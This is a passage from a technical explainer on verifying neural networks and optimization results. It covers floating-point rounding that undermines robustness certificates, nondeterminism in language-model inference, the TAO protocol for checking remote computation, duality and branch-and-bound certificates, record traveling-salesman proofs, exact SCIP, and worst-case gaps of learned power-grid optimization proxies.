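The number of possible inputs is a second obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that only runs a model may have to try every text up to the chosen length. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. Verification therefore needs a set of texts that can be described compactly, such as all texts that fit a given pattern.

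Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such a set to study parts of GPT-2. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, so they enclose the lists for a word and its synonyms in a convex shape. Researchers train simpler networks to imitate layers of GPT-2 so that people can interpret those layers. For each layer, a verifier computes an upper limit on the difference between the imitation and the original. Training one imitation with verification in mind lowered this limit by about 90 percent. The verifier also checked whether the 20 features most active in the imitation on the original sentence stay among the top 20 when the wording changes, but it could prove this for only two or three of them.

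The instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases. The proofs also cover each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff construct the set of inputs to each layer from examples, because verifiers cannot yet follow the original set through the full model. The result is therefore not a guarantee about everything GPT-2 may compute when the wording changes.

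*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token after small changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method multiplies an estimate of the error by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the wrong certificates that tests had revealed, but lowered the share of cases certified at one size of change from 54 to 40 percent. Because the factor is chosen using tests, these certificates are not proofs.

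## Checking that the proof covers the network that runs

A verifier usually proves a property of the *theoretical network*, which is the network as a function on real numbers. Users get their answers from the *deployed network*, which is the same network as a particular machine computes it, with rounding after each operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. All four took part in the 2026 competition. Their proofs do not show whether the deployed network has the same property.

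### How rounding can break a proven property

Some networks use the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues give two inputs for which this fails in 32-bit arithmetic:

- For x = 15, the denominator is exactly 16, and the result is 0.9375.
- For x = 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but the machine rounds it up to 16.00000381. The result is 0.93749994.

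The larger input gives the smaller output, so a proof that SoftSign never decreases holds for the theoretical function but not for the deployed one.

Szász and colleagues define what a verifier would have to prove instead. Their *deployment environment* is everything that can affect the result, including the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. The specification must hold for every input in the region that the machine can represent, and for every output the environment can produce from that input, however rare. Neither this proof nor a proof for exact arithmetic implies the other, because rounding can push an output over a limit, but it can also turn a slightly negative output into zero and so make a false specification true.

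### The first false certificates

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that this difference can invalidate robustness proofs. Jia and Rinard applied MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programs, to networks that classify handwritten digits or small color images. They ran each network with five implementations of convolution, the operation that computes weighted sums over small patches of an image.

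For each implementation, they found pairs of images that contradicted the verifier. MIPVerify had certified that every image within a certain distance of the first image would get the same class as the first. The second image was within that distance, but the deployed network put it in a different class.

These failures occur where the theoretical network satisfies the specification by less than the rounding error. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most a millionth, the outputs jumped irregularly, although the exact outputs would have changed linearly. The five implementations also made different errors, so an image that refutes a proof for one implementation may not refute it for another.

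Murray reports a search for false certificates in three networks that nobody had tampered with. At the usual sizes of image change, the search found none among the certified test images. It found them only for changes of about two millionths or less.

Murray then altered the networks' weights to make rounding errors large. The altered digit network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, and a certifier that assumed exact arithmetic certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered network that classifies small color images, at least 370 certificates were false, 7.9 percent of those issued. The danger is therefore small for developers who verify their own networks, but much greater for a regulator who receives a network from someone with a reason to deceive them.

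### Why the order of a sum matters

Szász and colleagues use a sum of three numbers to show how a machine's result can fall outside the range that interval arithmetic computes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the machine numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

| Order of addition | Machine's result | Interval for this order |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,218 only |
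| (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 to 16,777,220 |

A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets an interval that contains the exact sum, so the interval is correct for the theoretical network. If the deployed network adds the large number first, its result lies outside that interval.

Szász and colleagues prove three general facts about such sums:

- The interval for a given order contains the machine's result for the same order. At every step, the lower end rounds down and the upper end rounds up, so ordinary rounding can't leave the interval.
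- If the machine may use any order, a verifier that follows just one order can miss a possible result.
- The order that produces the lowest machine result gives a valid lower bound, but starting with the largest number doesn't always find it. For 16,777,216 and three numbers of 1.25, starting with the largest gives 16,777,222, while starting with the smallest gives 16,777,220.

There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the largest or smallest result among them is NP-hard. Linear relaxation has the same weakness as interval arithmetic, because it reduces to interval arithmetic for a sum of constants. All the verifiers they tested could be made to certify networks that behave differently when deployed.

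But the standard error bound for sums holds for every order of addition, so a verifier doesn't have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. In the example, each number goes through at most two additions, so the error is at most slightly more than 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 16,777,218, or about 2. The resulting range, from about 16,777,216 to 16,777,220, contains both results.

### Certificates that include rounding

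Murray extends this bound to whole networks. The method uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the lead of the winning class over another class can change. In exact arithmetic, if the input changes by at most ε, the lead falls by at most L·ε. This doesn't hold in floating point, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier therefore starts with the lead the machine computed and subtracts three quantities:

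1. a bound on the rounding error for the original input;
2. L·ε, the most that the exact lead can fall;
3. a bound on the rounding error for any other input within ε.

If the remainder is positive for every competing class, the deployed network always chooses the same class. For example, suppose the lead is 0.5, L is 2 and ε is 0.2, which leaves 0.1 in exact arithmetic. Rounding bounds of 0.03 and 0.04 reduce this to 0.03, so the certificate is valid. If both bounds were 0.06, the certifier would have to reject the input, even if the network is robust there.

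Murray measured the cost on full test sets. The last column uses extra measurements from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment.

| Task | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit arithmetic | The same, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST-ByClass) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
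| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small color pictures (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The networks for characters and color pictures have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference between them. Rounding errors grow with the magnitude of the input, and the color pictures are about 207 times as large as the change the network must withstand, compared with 35 times for the characters.

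The certifier takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. Rounding doesn't reduce the number of certificates for 64-bit networks, but the method certifies nothing for 16-bit networks. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory also doesn't cover hardware that departs from standard rounding.

### Other remedies and their costs

GPUPoly, the verifier that Müller and colleagues built for large image networks, rounds all its intervals outward and also widens the terms of every sum to allow for reordering. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that this widening technique doesn't guarantee coverage of every order of execution, contrary to what Müller and colleagues state. For example, a machine that adds nine ones to 16,777,216 one at a time returns 16,777,216, but a verifier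 that adds the ones first gets a lower bound above that, even with widening.

In 32-bit mode, GPUPoly also fails to verify most of the images it can verify in 64-bit mode. On four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison, it verified at most 0.02 percent of the test images in 32-bit mode, compared with 41 to 74 percent in 64-bit mode.

Another approach is to write the network as a C program and give it to an ordinary software verifier, which can follow each rounded operation. Manino and colleagues built 912 such tests with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, eight established tools answered 11 percent of the tests correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Functions such as the hyperbolic tangent are also hard to verify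 because their rounding depends on the mathematical library, but giving the tools the library's code improved the results only slightly.

*Fixed-point arithmetic* stores numbers as whole-number multiples of a fixed unit, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest it as a solution, as do Szász and colleagues. But converting a trained network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its weights, so the developer has to verify the converted network, which may also be less accurate.

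The developer can also fix the order of operations. Interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order and number format. The proof then depends on details few users see, and a library update that reorders one sum can invalidate it.

### When a language model gives different answers

Language models show how common reordering is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that even at *temperature zero*, when a model always chooses the token with the highest score, its answer to a prompt can change depending on whether the system processes that prompt alone or together with others. This affects benchmarks, regression tests and workflows in which one model grades another, because they usually depend on repeatable output.

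Besides rounding, the variation depends on how a server groups requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the programs for individual operations, called *kernels*, can return identical results whenever their inputs have the same shape. A server combines requests from several users into a *batch*, whose size depends on how many requests arrive, and the software may choose a different order of addition for each size. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two different answers, even though the server would repeat its answer if it received exactly the same batch.

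Whether rounding changes the text depends on how close the scores of the best tokens are. If rounding changes each score by at most D, a token that leads by more than 2D stays in first place. If the lead is smaller, another token may take first place, and the model then continues from a different text.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities across several models, batch sizes and types of graphics processor. The size of the variation was similar across models. It was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The way models turn scores into probabilities explains this pattern, because a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.01, this is 0.0025 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when p is 0.99.

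A benchmark result from a single setup does not show this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures it by testing four language models on mathematics and programming problems, running each number format in 12 different setups, and calculating the standard deviation of the accuracy.

*Batch-invariant* kernels remove this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems with such kernels return bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches. However, the software can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch size. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO* that enforcing a fixed order also means giving up the hardware makers' mature libraries and redesigning parallel sums by hand.

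A kernel can make the same rounding error every time, so identical outputs can still be inaccurate. If the model chooses tokens at random, repeating an answer also requires starting the random number generator from the same value.

### Checking a remote computation

Suppose a user pays a provider to run a public model and wants to know whether the provider secretly used a cheaper one. Another person could run the model again and compare the results. But requiring every bit to match would reject honest providers whose processors add numbers in a different order. TAO, the system that Yao and colleagues built, therefore accepts any result within a certain range. It works as follows:

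1. The provider returns the answer and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the computation.
2. Anyone can repeat the computation and challenge the result if the difference is too large.
3. The provider splits the disputed computation into parts. The challenger names the first part with too large a difference, and they repeat this until a single operation remains. With ten parts per round, a computation of 10,000 operations takes four rounds.
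4. A checker compares the provider's result for that operation with a theoretical error bound. If the result is within the bound, a committee can repeat the operation and apply a stricter limit.

To set the stricter limits, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of graphics processor. For each operation, they recorded the largest differences between processors and tripled them. For transformers, the observed differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. When no one challenges a result, the system adds about 0.3 percent to the response time of the language model Qwen3-8B.

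Accepting a range of results also allows dishonest changes. Yao and colleagues tested how often a provider could change a model's answer while keeping the result of every operation within that range. The table shows the highest success rate among five groups of target answers.

| Accepted range | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
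| Probabilistic error bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Limits from measurements | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the three bounds, only the worst-case bound follows from standard rounding without assumptions about how errors are distributed, but it is far too loose. The probabilistic bound holds for each sum with at least 99.93 percent probability, which would still allow about 670 violations in an operation with a million sums. The theory alone therefore doesn't protect an honest provider from a false accusation.

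The limits set from measurements performed best, stopping every attack in the test and causing no disputes in 1,000 honest runs per setting. These results are experimental, so a stronger attack might succeed, or a new type of processor might exceed the limits. The protocol also relies on somebody repeating the computation before the deadline and on most of the committee being honest. Even then, an accepted result shows only that the provider's computation was close to the model's, and the model's answer could still be wrong.

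### What to state in a claim about a deployed network

A claim about a deployed network should fix at least these four things:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Format | The number format of the inputs, weights and running sums, and the rounding rule |
| Order | Either one fixed order of operations, including the batch size, or a proof that covers every order |
| Library | The version, the algorithm for each operation, and whether it replaces numbers very close to zero with zero |
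| Hardware | The processor models, or the arithmetic rules that any permitted processor must follow |

A change to any of these requires a new proof, unless the old one already covers it. For one of Murray's digit images, the claim could read: "For every 32-bit input within a distance of 0.3 of this image, the network returns the same class on any processor that rounds each operation to the nearest 32-bit number, in whatever order it adds the products."

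## Certifying how far a decision is from the optimum

For a demand of 100 megawatts, the generator program stops at 70 and 30, although 67 and 33 would cost less. For many problems nobody knows the best decision, but it is often still possible to bound how much a decision wastes by proving a limit that no decision's cost can fall below.

A *feasible solution* is a decision that satisfies all of a problem's constraints, and an *optimum* is a feasible solution with the lowest cost. The *optimality gap* of a feasible solution is its cost minus the lowest possible cost. A *lower bound* is a number no greater than the cost of any feasible solution. A feasible solution's *certified gap* is its cost minus a proven lower bound, and it is never smaller than the optimality gap. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, call such bounds dual bounds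 and describe them as central to proving that a solution is optimal. Maximization problems use upper bounds instead.

### A lower bound from a price

Suppose generator A now costs 20 dollars per megawatt-hour and B costs 50. Each can deliver up to 100 megawatts, and demand is 150. The cheapest plan runs A at 100 and B at 50, for 4,500 dollars an hour. An operator who runs them at 90 and 60 pays 4,800, so the optimality gap is 300 dollars an hour.

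An operator who doesn't know the cheapest plan can still bound the gap. Choose any price p per megawatt-hour. Since the loads a and b add up to 150, the cost of a split is

20a + 50b = 150p + (20 − p)a + (50 − p)b.

Each load lies between 0 and 100, so we can find the lowest value of each term separately. For p = 45:

- 150p is 6,750.
- (20 − 45)a is at least −2,500.
- (50 − 45)b is at least 0.

No split can therefore cost less than 4,250 dollars, and the certified gap of the 90/60 split is 550. Other prices give other bounds:

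| Price p | Lower bound | Certified gap of the 90/60 split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| 45 | 4,250 | 550 |
| 50 | 4,500 | 300 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 800 |

A poorly chosen price overstates the gap, but no price can hide any of it.

The same method proves that 60 and 30 was the cheapest split of 90 megawatts when the costs were 0.1a² and 0.2b² euros. With a price of 12, the cost of any split is 1,080 + (0.1a² − 12a) + (0.2b² − 12b). The first bracket has a minimum of −360 at a = 60, and the second has a minimum of −180 at b = 30. Every split therefore costs at least 1,080 − 360 − 180 = 540 euros, and the split of 60 and 30 costs exactly that.

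### Duality

Looking for the price that gives the highest lower bound is an optimization problem too, known as the *dual* of the original problem, the *primal*. The dual of a linear program is also a linear program. For the two generators with fixed prices, it has the price p and two further numbers, s and t, one for each capacity limit:

- Maximize 150p − 100s − 100t.
- p − s must be at most 20, and p − t at most 50.
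- s and t must not be negative.

Any numbers that meet these conditions give a valid lower bound. The cost 20a + 50b is at least (p − s)a + (p − t)b, which equals 150p − sa − tb. Since neither load exceeds 100, this is at least 150p − 100s − 100t.

The best choice is p = 50, s = 30 and t = 0. One more megawatt of demand would cost 50 dollars an hour (p), because B would have to supply it, and one more megawatt of capacity at A would save 30 dollars an hour (s).

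If a linear program has an optimum, its dual has a solution whose bound equals the optimal value. This fact, *strong duality*, means every optimum of a linear program has a certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check a certificate grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

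*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses such bounds to judge a learned model's answers without knowing the optimum. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the lower bound. Dividing by the decision's cost instead can understate how far the decision is from the optimum. For example, the 90/60 split costs 6.67 percent more than the optimum, but dividing the exact bound's gap of 300 by the split's cost of 4,800 gives only 6.25 percent. Dividing by the lower bound gives 6.67 percent at a price of 50 and 12.9 percent at a price of 45.

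### Branch and bound for whole-number decisions

When some variables must be whole numbers, even the best price may leave a gap. Suppose demand falls to 80 megawatts and each generator has an additional fixed cost for every hour it is on, 1,500 dollars for A and 500 for B. Each generator has a variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when off, and its load in megawatts can be at most 100 times this variable. Running only A costs 1,500 + 1,600 = 3,100 dollars an hour.

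A solver starts with a *relaxation*, in which the variables may take any value between 0 and 1. A can then be 80 percent on and incur 80 percent of its fixed cost, for a total of 2,800 dollars. This total is a lower bound because the relaxation allows every real plan as well as others. The plan of running only A therefore has a certified gap of 300 dollars.

Branch and bound, which network verifiers use to split sets of inputs, removes this gap:

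1. Divide the plans into those with A on and those with A off.
2. With A on, the fixed cost is 1,500 whatever A delivers. Supplying all 80 megawatts from A is then cheapest, for 3,100 dollars.
3. With A off, B has to supply everything. Even if B could be 80 percent on, this would cost 4,000 + 400 = 4,400 dollars. That is more than 3,100, so the solver discards all these plans without examining them further.

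No plan costs less than 3,100 dollars. With n on-or-off decisions there can be 2ⁿ branches, and the number the solver has to examine depends mainly on how tight its bounds are. Solvers therefore tighten the bounds by adding *cutting planes*, constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but the relaxation's current solution doesn't.

Even if a user stops the solver early, the search guarantees that every solution costs at least as much as the best one found so far or the lowest bound among the unfinished branches, whichever is lower.

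### Why proving a tour shortest is hard

The *traveling salesman problem* is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once. Anyone can check the length of a proposed tour by adding up its distances, so the question "is there a tour of at most L kilometers?" is in NP. A question is in *coNP* if every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a certificate that a computer can check quickly.

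A certificate for "no" would have to show that every tour is too long. The question is NP-complete, so if every "no" had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe they differ. If they do, some lists of cities have an optimal tour that no short proof can show to be optimal. Linear programs don't have this difficulty, since a feasible solution proves that a value is achievable and a dual solution with the same value proves that no lower one is.

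A computer doesn't have to try every tour, because lower bounds let it exclude most of them without looking at them. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That would be about right for a machine that tried every tour at a rate of a billion a second, because 22 cities have about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours.

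The bounds come from a relaxation that gives every link between two cities a value from 0 to 1. In a tour, the links used have the value 1 and all others 0, so the values at each city add up to 2. Two separate loops also satisfy this rule, so the program adds a rule that the values of the links between any group of cities and the rest must add up to at least 2. It keeps adding rules that all tours satisfy, which raises the lower bound. When progress slows, it branches, for example into tours that use a certain link and tours that don't.

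In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues used this approach to solve a problem with 49 American cities. They published the tour with a dual solution short enough to check by hand, according to *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009).

### The largest solved tours

The largest traveling salesman instance solved to proven optimality has 85,900 cities, which are points in a chip design from Bell Laboratories. The University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* reports about 136 processor-years of computing between February 2005 and April 2006. In August 2026 the university's *Traveling Salesman Problem* home page still listed no larger solved instance.

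A tour of 81,998 South Korean bars, solved in 2025, is the largest based on actual roads and paths. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares it with earlier tours of this kind. The total times are rough estimates.

| Stops | Year | Subproblems in the search | Total processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
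| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 stores in Japan | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The search for the Korean tour was so much smaller because the team spent longer improving the relaxation and compared 16 ways of branching at every split. They can't rule out luck with this instance, since repeating such computations often enough to find out would take too long.

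Finding the tour took far less time than proving it optimal. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour 0.09 percent longer than the optimum. By the next day he had a tour of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. The team needed about two more months to prove that no tour is shorter.

For the chip, Applegate and colleagues published a certificate containing the tour, the search tree and a dual solution for every branch that the search did not split further. The tour is 142,382,641 units long. Before any branching, the lower bound was within 963 units of this length, a gap of less than 0.001 percent. All the distances are whole numbers, so proving a bound above 142,382,640 in every branch was enough to show that no tour is shorter.

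The checker has 6,646 lines of code and doesn't use a linear-programming solver. It ran for about 569 hours, roughly 1/2,100 as long as the original computation. Confirming 826 unusual cutting planes took nearly all of that time, while checking the bounds in the branches took 70 seconds.

Even when an instance is too large to solve, its certified gap can be very small. The World TSP has 1,904,711 cities, and nobody knows its shortest tour. The University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* gives a lower bound of 7,512,218,268, proved in 2007, and a tour of length 7,515,770,584 from June 2020. That tour is at most 0.047 percent longer than the shortest possible, and somebody has since found a better one.

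### How close a fast algorithm can get

Some methods have a guaranteed maximum gap that holds for every instance and is known before they run. The smallest gap that can be guaranteed varies greatly, even among problems that are equally hard to solve exactly.

In the *knapsack problem*, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the most valuable set that a bag can carry. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It can be solved with a table that records the smallest weight that achieves each possible total value, but the table becomes far too long if the values have 30 digits.

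Rounding the values shortens the table. Suppose there are ten items, each light enough for the bag by itself, and the most valuable is worth 1,000,000 dollars. The method works as follows:

1. Round every value down to a multiple of 1,000 dollars. A set of at most ten items loses less than 10,000 dollars.
2. Use the table to find the best set for the rounded values. It needs about 10,000 rows instead of up to ten million.
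3. This set is worth at most 10,000 dollars less than the true best set. The best set is worth at least 1,000,000 dollars, so the loss is at most 1 percent.

Rounding to multiples of 100 dollars lowers the limit to 0.1 percent and makes the table ten times longer. An algorithm can therefore approximate the knapsack problem to within any error above zero in a reasonable time.

*MAX-3SAT* is the problem of finding values that satisfy as many as possible of a list of 3-SAT conditions, each with three different variables. A condition such as "p or q or not r" fails for only one of the eight combinations of its variables, so choosing values by coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average. A program can achieve at least this share without chance by setting one variable at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average if the remaining variables were set by coin toss.

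In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that no fast algorithm for MAX-3SAT can guarantee to satisfy any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the maximum possible number of conditions, unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. Even distinguishing lists whose conditions can all hold together from lists in which at most 87.6 percent can is NP-hard.

The barrier also affects certificates. Unless NP equals coNP, some lists have no short proof that their conditions can't all hold, even though at most 87.6 percent of them can. For such lists, a short certificate can't reduce the certified gap much below one eighth of the conditions, even for an optimal solution. A solver may still find tight bounds for the lists that arise in practice.

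### What a solver means by "optimal"

Solvers usually report "optimal" when the certified gap falls below a small limit, the *gap tolerance*. In tests of the open-source solver SCIP, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, 2025) counted a nonlinear problem as solved once the relative gap reached 10⁻⁴ or the absolute gap reached 10⁻⁶. For the plan that costs 4,500 dollars an hour, a relative gap of 10⁻⁴ means the plan could cost up to 45 cents an hour more than the optimum.

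Most solvers also have a *feasibility tolerance*, which lets a solution violate the constraints slightly. This is usually harmless, but it can greatly change the answer if a constraint contains a very large number. Suppose somebody models the 80-megawatt problem with the rule that A's load is at most 10,000,000 times its on-or-off variable, and enters the limit of 100 megawatts separately. The rule is correct if the variable is exactly 0 or 1. But a solver that accepts anything within 0.00001 of a whole number can set the variable to 0.000008. A then delivers 80 megawatts but is charged only 1.2 cents of its 1,500-dollar fixed cost. The solver reports an optimal cost of 1,600.01 dollars, although no real plan costs less than 3,100.

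Rounding can also make a lower bound false. Suppose a solver's dual solution for the 150-megawatt problem is p = 50.01, s = 30 and t = 0. The formula gives a bound of 4,501.50 dollars, which is above the true minimum of 4,500. The bound is false because p − s is 20.01 and p − t is 50.01, and both exceed their limits. Raising s to 30.01 and t to 0.01 restores the conditions and gives a valid bound of 4,499.50. Applegate and colleagues repaired their dual solutions in a similar way, storing the numbers in fixed-point form so that additions and subtractions caused no rounding errors.

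Such errors seem to be uncommon in ordinary problems. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked SCIP's decisions in exact arithmetic and confirmed the overwhelming majority, even on numerically difficult problems. Problems with a feasible solution typically had fewer than ten unconfirmed branches each. In some cases SCIP had accepted a slightly infeasible solution and then discarded branches because their bounds were no better than that solution's value. One wrongly discarded branch is enough to lose the optimum, so this result doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right.

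### Exact solvers

Since version 10.0, released in November 2025, SCIP has included an exact mode for linear problems with whole-number variables. It reads all the data as fractions and uses no tolerances.

Solving every relaxation with fractions would take too long, so the exact mode does much of its computation in floating point, rounding in the direction that keeps each bound valid. It calls an exact linear-programming solver when this approach fails or a decision is close. If a floating-point method finds a promising solution, SCIP fixes its whole-number variables and recomputes the others exactly.

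Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against programming mistakes, so SCIP can also write a certificate. The format, VIPR, comes from *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016). A proof in this format combines three kinds of steps:

- Add up known constraints with suitable weights. For example, 50 times "a + b = 150" minus 30 times "a ≤ 100" proves that 20a + 50b is at least 4,500.
- Round a limit on a whole number, so that x ≤ 2.5 becomes x ≤ 2.
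- Prove the same bound for two cases that cover everything, such as A on and A off.

SCIP simplifies the problem before the search, a step called *presolving*, and its certificate proves optimality only for the simplified problem. A second certificate confirms that the final solution is feasible for the original problem and has the stated objective value, but does not rule out a better solution. A separate method can certify presolving, but only if all variables are 0 or 1 and the data are whole numbers.

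The checker can also be wrong. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) presents simple VIPR certificates for which the standard checker gives incorrect or ambiguous answers, although an established solver is unlikely to produce such certificates. Users who want more assurance can run a second checker that has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with SCIP's default settings on a standard collection of problems, with a limit of two hours per run. They also tested a floating-point version with only the features that the exact mode also has.

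| Setting | Runs solved to optimality | Average time on runs that all three solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 seconds |
| Floating point, reduced features | 235 | 223 seconds |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 seconds |

The exact mode was 6.8 times slower than the default on runs that all three settings solved, and 10.8 times slower on runs that at least one solved. The second figure understates the difference, because runs that reached the time limit might have taken much longer. Compared with a setting that had the same features, the exact mode was 3.6 and 2.6 times slower, respectively, so part of the slowdown comes from features it lacks. Writing and checking a certificate takes no longer than solving the problem.

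A certificate applies only to the problem in the file, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) points out. If the file lists an estimated cost of 50 dollars for B but the actual cost is 15, the plan with A at 100 megawatts and B at 50 has a certified gap of zero but wastes 250 dollars an hour.

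## Measuring the gap of a learned decision-maker

A solver that runs for hours can certify a tight gap, but a grid operator may need thousands of decisions in that time. Simulating one day, hour by hour, under 10,000 possible demand patterns takes 240,000 separate optimizations. An *optimization proxy* is a trained model that predicts the solution to such a problem in place of a solver. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes proxies that combine a neural network with a layer that repairs or completes the network's output so that the decision satisfies the constraints.

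Generators A and B cost 20 and 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, and each can deliver up to 100 megawatts. If demand is 150 megawatts and the network predicts 80 for A and 50 for B, the plan falls 20 short. One repair rule moves every generator the same fraction of the way to its upper limit. A has 20 megawatts to spare and B has 50, so each moves 2/7 of the way, to about 85.7 and 64.3. The repaired plan meets the demand but costs about 4,929 dollars an hour, while the cheapest plan that meets it costs 4,500.

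### Average gap and worst-case gap

Developers usually report a proxy's average gap on test problems. For example, a crude proxy might always assign 60 percent of demand to A and 40 percent to B, for demands between 50 and 150 megawatts. Its plans cost 32 dollars per megawatt-hour. If all demands in this range are equally likely, its average gap is 825 dollars an hour. The largest gap is 1,200 dollars an hour, at a demand of 100 megawatts, where A could have supplied everything.

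In larger problems the difference can be much greater. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (*Learning Optimal Power Flow*, 2020) computed what they describe as the first worst-case guarantees for neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run a power grid. For each grid, they sampled 100,000 demand patterns, with every load between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum, and trained on 80,000 of them. The table gives the gaps as percentages of the generation cost at full load, averaged over five networks per grid. A *bus* is a point in the grid where lines, generators or loads connect.

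| Grid | Average gap on test samples | Largest gap in all samples | Proven worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.04% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 39 buses | 0.00% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 57 buses | −0.01% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 118 buses | 0.00% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The negative average is possible because these networks had no full repair step. A plan that breaks a limit can cost less than the best plan that respects every limit, so an average near zero may partly reflect savings from breaking limits. In the 118-bus grid, the worst violation of a generator's limits was 998 megawatts, nearly a quarter of the maximum load.

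Random samples miss the worst case because it can depend on many loads at once. Suppose it occurs only when 30 of the 99 loads in the 118-bus grid are all in the top tenth of their ranges. If the loads vary independently, one sample in 10³⁰ meets this condition.

Venzke and colleagues found the worst cases at the edges of the input range. For three grids, they cut 8 percentage points from each end, leaving loads between 68 and 92 percent. This lowered every worst-case figure for costs and violations to less than a fifth of its original value. A developer can therefore train a network on a wider range than the range expected in use and claim the guarantee only for the narrower one. But this pattern was observed in particular networks, and the crude proxy for two generators has its worst case in the middle of its range, at the demand where A reaches its limit.

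### Turning two optimizations into one

To find the worst-case gap, a verifier must solve this problem:

maximize c(x, f(x)) − Φ(x) over all inputs x in the stated set.

Here f(x) is the proxy's decision for the input x, c is the cost of a decision, and Φ(x) is the lowest possible cost for that input. A mixed-integer program can encode the network. But Φ usually has no formula, so computing it for even one input means solving another optimization problem.

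Venzke and colleagues replaced Φ with the conditions that identify an optimum of a linear program. These conditions involve the dual prices and add a yes-or-no variable for every limit on a generator or line. On the 118-bus grid, solving two such problems took 25.6 minutes. On grids with 162 and 300 buses, the solver didn't finish within three hours.

Chen and colleagues proved that the verifier doesn't need these conditions. Their version lets the solver choose both the input x and a second decision y, which only has to be feasible:

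maximize c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose x and y give the largest possible difference, but some other feasible decision for x costs less than y. Replacing y with that decision would make the difference larger, which contradicts the assumption. So y must be an optimal decision for x, and the difference is the proxy's true gap.

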